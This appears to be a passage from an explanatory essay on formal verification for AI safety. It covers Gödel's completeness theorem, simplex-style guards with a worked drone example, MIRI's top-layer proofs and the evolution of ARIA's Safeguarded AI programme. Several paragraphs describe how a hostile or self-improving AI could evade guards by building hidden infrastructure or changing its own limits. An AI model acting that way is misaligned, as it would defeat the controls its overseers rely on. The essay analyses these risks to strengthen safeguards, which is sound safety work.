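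A proof about the infrastructure an AI runs on is much easier to defend than a proof that the AI will do no harm. But as one critic pointed out, it also covers less, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro called that problem "potentially huge". He had designs for a world in which every AI runs on proved infrastructure, but thought the period before then would be the most dangerous.

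Dickson and Omohundro also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs but saw little sign that it would help with models of the world. AI-written proofs have since become easy to produce and plentiful, as Omohundro expected. The largest projects have produced proofs about software and mathematics, where the model is exact or nearly exact.

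Dickson expected AI of human ability to be little help with the models because it would only add more experts to problems that experts had already worked on for decades. This argument is less convincing now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for even longer. But a model of the human body also has to agree with measurements, which take time to make however capable the modeller is.

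### What Gödel's completeness theorem covers

Omohundro claimed, based on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, that if a system has a safety property, a proof of it exists. He said people should find that proof and make it public. He complained that critics had misunderstood him as claiming that formal methods could discover the right rules for any safety property people might want.

The theorem, from 1929, concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about "every" and "some". It states that if a sentence is true in every structure that fits a set of axioms, then the axioms are enough to prove it. A structure is any collection of objects, real or imaginary. So if a sentence has no proof from the axioms, it is false in some structure that fits them, though that structure need not be the real world.

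Suppose the axioms describe the drone's motors, brakes and sensors but leave out wind. The drone flies at a sheltered site where gusts never exceed 15 metres per second, and it would always stay inside its polygon, so it has the safety property. But this can't be proved from the axioms, because they also fit an imaginary site with hurricanes. If the engineer adds the axiom that no gust exceeds 15 metres per second, a proof may then be possible. Gödel's theorem doesn't show whether the new axiom is true, though, and the proof would be just as valid if the axiom were false.

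Even when the system is a pure computation, a true claim about its behaviour may be unprovable from the chosen axioms. Suppose a program searches through every proof from a set of axioms T and opens a valve if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the valve never opens. But if T also includes basic arithmetic, it cannot prove that the valve stays shut, because Gödel showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. This is compatible with his completeness theorem, because T also holds in structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, and in some of these the search succeeds.

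A real computer has limited memory, so it could not carry on this search for ever. If the axioms describe such a machine completely and nothing outside can affect it, every safety property it has can be proved, in principle, by checking all its states. But a machine with only a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466, so the existence of such a proof is no help unless somebody can find a much shorter one. Omohundro's advice to design systems with short proofs is good, but it doesn't depend on Gödel.

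He acknowledged the need for unproved axioms. He suggested treating well-supported assumptions in physics as cryptographers treat theirs, by adding them to the axioms and keeping them as few as possible. He warned that a powerful AI might control matter precisely enough to violate some of them, though he thought this unlikely. He also wanted a rigorous way to calculate how much confidence each assumption deserves, but did not think the philosophical groundwork for one existed.

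### Proving only the guard

Engineers who can't specify everything a complex system should do can still prove that a small guard keeps it within limits. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design that Klein described for aircraft, called the simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A monitor hands control from a complex controller to a simple, thoroughly checked one when the machine gets too close to danger. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller had a backup based on the well-tried control rules of the older 747.

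The monitor has to act early enough. Suppose a drone is flying straight at the edge of its polygon at 20 metres per second, in still air. Its speed can rise or fall by at most 5 metres per second each second. The backup needs half a second to take over, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres.

1. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates towards the edge during the half-second. The drone covers 10.6 metres and reaches 22.5 metres per second.
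2. Braking from that speed takes 22.5² / (2 × 5), or 50.6 metres.
3. With the 5 metres of possible error, the total is about 66 metres. The monitor must act before the measured distance to the edge falls below this.

If the monitor makes the same calculation for every speed and direction, the drone cannot leave the polygon, no matter who or what is flying it. The proof doesn't depend on the complex controller, so, as with certificates, the unproved part can keep changing without affecting the theorem.

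A guard needs a safe state it can always reach, such as hovering or landing, and a boundary it can measure. Its designers also need to know how much warning it requires.

The obvious safe state for a self-improving AI is switched off. This works well for an AI that does research in a single data centre, where stopping the computers causes no accident. It works less well once hospitals or power grids depend on the AI, and it fails if copies are running elsewhere. Switching the AI off also does not remove faulty code it has already written for other systems.

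Some useful boundaries are measurable. A guard can count the data leaving a building, limit the computing power a program uses, or refuse any new permission without a person's signature. But the early argument was about changes that damage an AI's goals, and no instrument measures how far an AI's present goals are from bad ones. Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text may provide a warning, but not yet a reliable one.

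The required warning is the hardest to supply. The 66 metres came from the drone's known limits, and nobody has an equivalent formula for how capable an AI may become before it is too late to stop it. Self-improvement also changes the limits. If the drone doubled its acceleration by fitting a new motor but kept the same brakes, it would need about 79 metres. A guard still set to trigger at 66 metres could let it overshoot the edge by more than 12 metres. A guard for a self-improving AI would have to rely on limits that the AI cannot change, such as the capacity of a cable.

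MIRI's suggestion of proving only an AI's top control layer is similar but not identical. MIRI expected that early general AIs might be built in layers, and cited work by Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster on autonomous vehicles. In their design, a small program of explicit rules makes the high-level decisions, while unproved components below it handle perception and movement. They prove that the program never chooses an action it believes to be dangerous. If the perception software misclassifies a person as a shadow, the vehicle may hit that person even though the theorem holds.

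A proof about the drone's guard limits where the drone can go, given some physics. A proof about a top layer limits what the AI will try to do, given its beliefs, which is closer to Yudkowsky's proposed theorem that an AI would always try to be Friendly. But today's AI agents mostly lack such a layer. The same network interprets the situation and decides what to do, so there is no short program of rules to prove things about. Developers can add ordinary code that checks each action before it happens, but that code is a guard and needs a boundary it can measure.

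### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to close the specification gap is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. Dalrymple (2023) set out the beliefs behind it in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. He expected that testing would be too unreliable for AI that could exploit situations beyond human experience, and that people would eventually build models of everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on. He accepted that formally verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, but thought such an AI could help people specify and solve particular tasks with certified results.

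ARIA gave the resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, £59 million. Dalrymple planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. One group of researchers would create a language for world models, specifications and certificates. A second would adapt leading AI models to write the world models, find the proofs and train controllers that were easy to verify. A third would test the results on real problems, such as balancing an electricity grid.

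The plan included a form of the simplex architecture. If the system could not verify its main controller's next action, it would switch to a backup with stronger guarantees and lower performance. It would also compare incoming data with the world model to detect when the world was not behaving as the proof assumed. This partly answers the objection about models, since a monitor may detect a false assumption before it causes harm, but it can't detect one that shows up only in the accident itself.

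Dalrymple looked for first applications where scientists already understood the problem, small differences at the start would not make the outcome unpredictable, and a working method existed for comparison. These conditions suit a demonstration, but self-improving AI meets none of them. His larger, political hope was that rival developers would agree to follow the safe route. He calculated that they might find this rational if the route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

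The University of Oxford announced in April 2025 that nine teams across the UK would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*). One team studied the supply of medicines. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. By June 2026 the team was working with companies to build and test products.

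By then the programme had changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained why the agency had cancelled the main competition for machine-learning funding shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said leading models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

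In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the plan from May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient, beginning with software that AI-assisted attackers could not break. Energy, transport and medical devices remained possible later targets. The programme's funding call invited teams to build and prove critical components or to attack them, and by August ARIA was accepting proposals for components on a rolling basis. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA article, describes projects that run in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep raising their aims.

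The theory remained unfinished. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed the theory's main product, a dissertation-length definition of the new languages, as an intended output, although several of the theory projects had closed. ARIA had produced models, theory and the beginnings of a toolkit, but had not yet shown an AI running part of the physical world under a certified limit on harm.

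ARIA cancelled the attempt before its main phase, citing the speed of AI progress rather than any failure to write specifications, so the cancellation is not evidence that such a demonstration is impossible. Still, when time became short, ARIA chose problems whose specifications engineers already know how to write. In December, an updated version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

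Ammann expects the specification gap to matter more as proofs become easier to produce. When AI agents write the proofs and a small program checks them, people mainly have to trust "the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and unexpected cases, and research on how the people affected by a system can help decide what risks are acceptable. It also plans to use AI to help write the specifications, and Ammann says it is an open question how far that help depends on the AI being reliable and well aligned.
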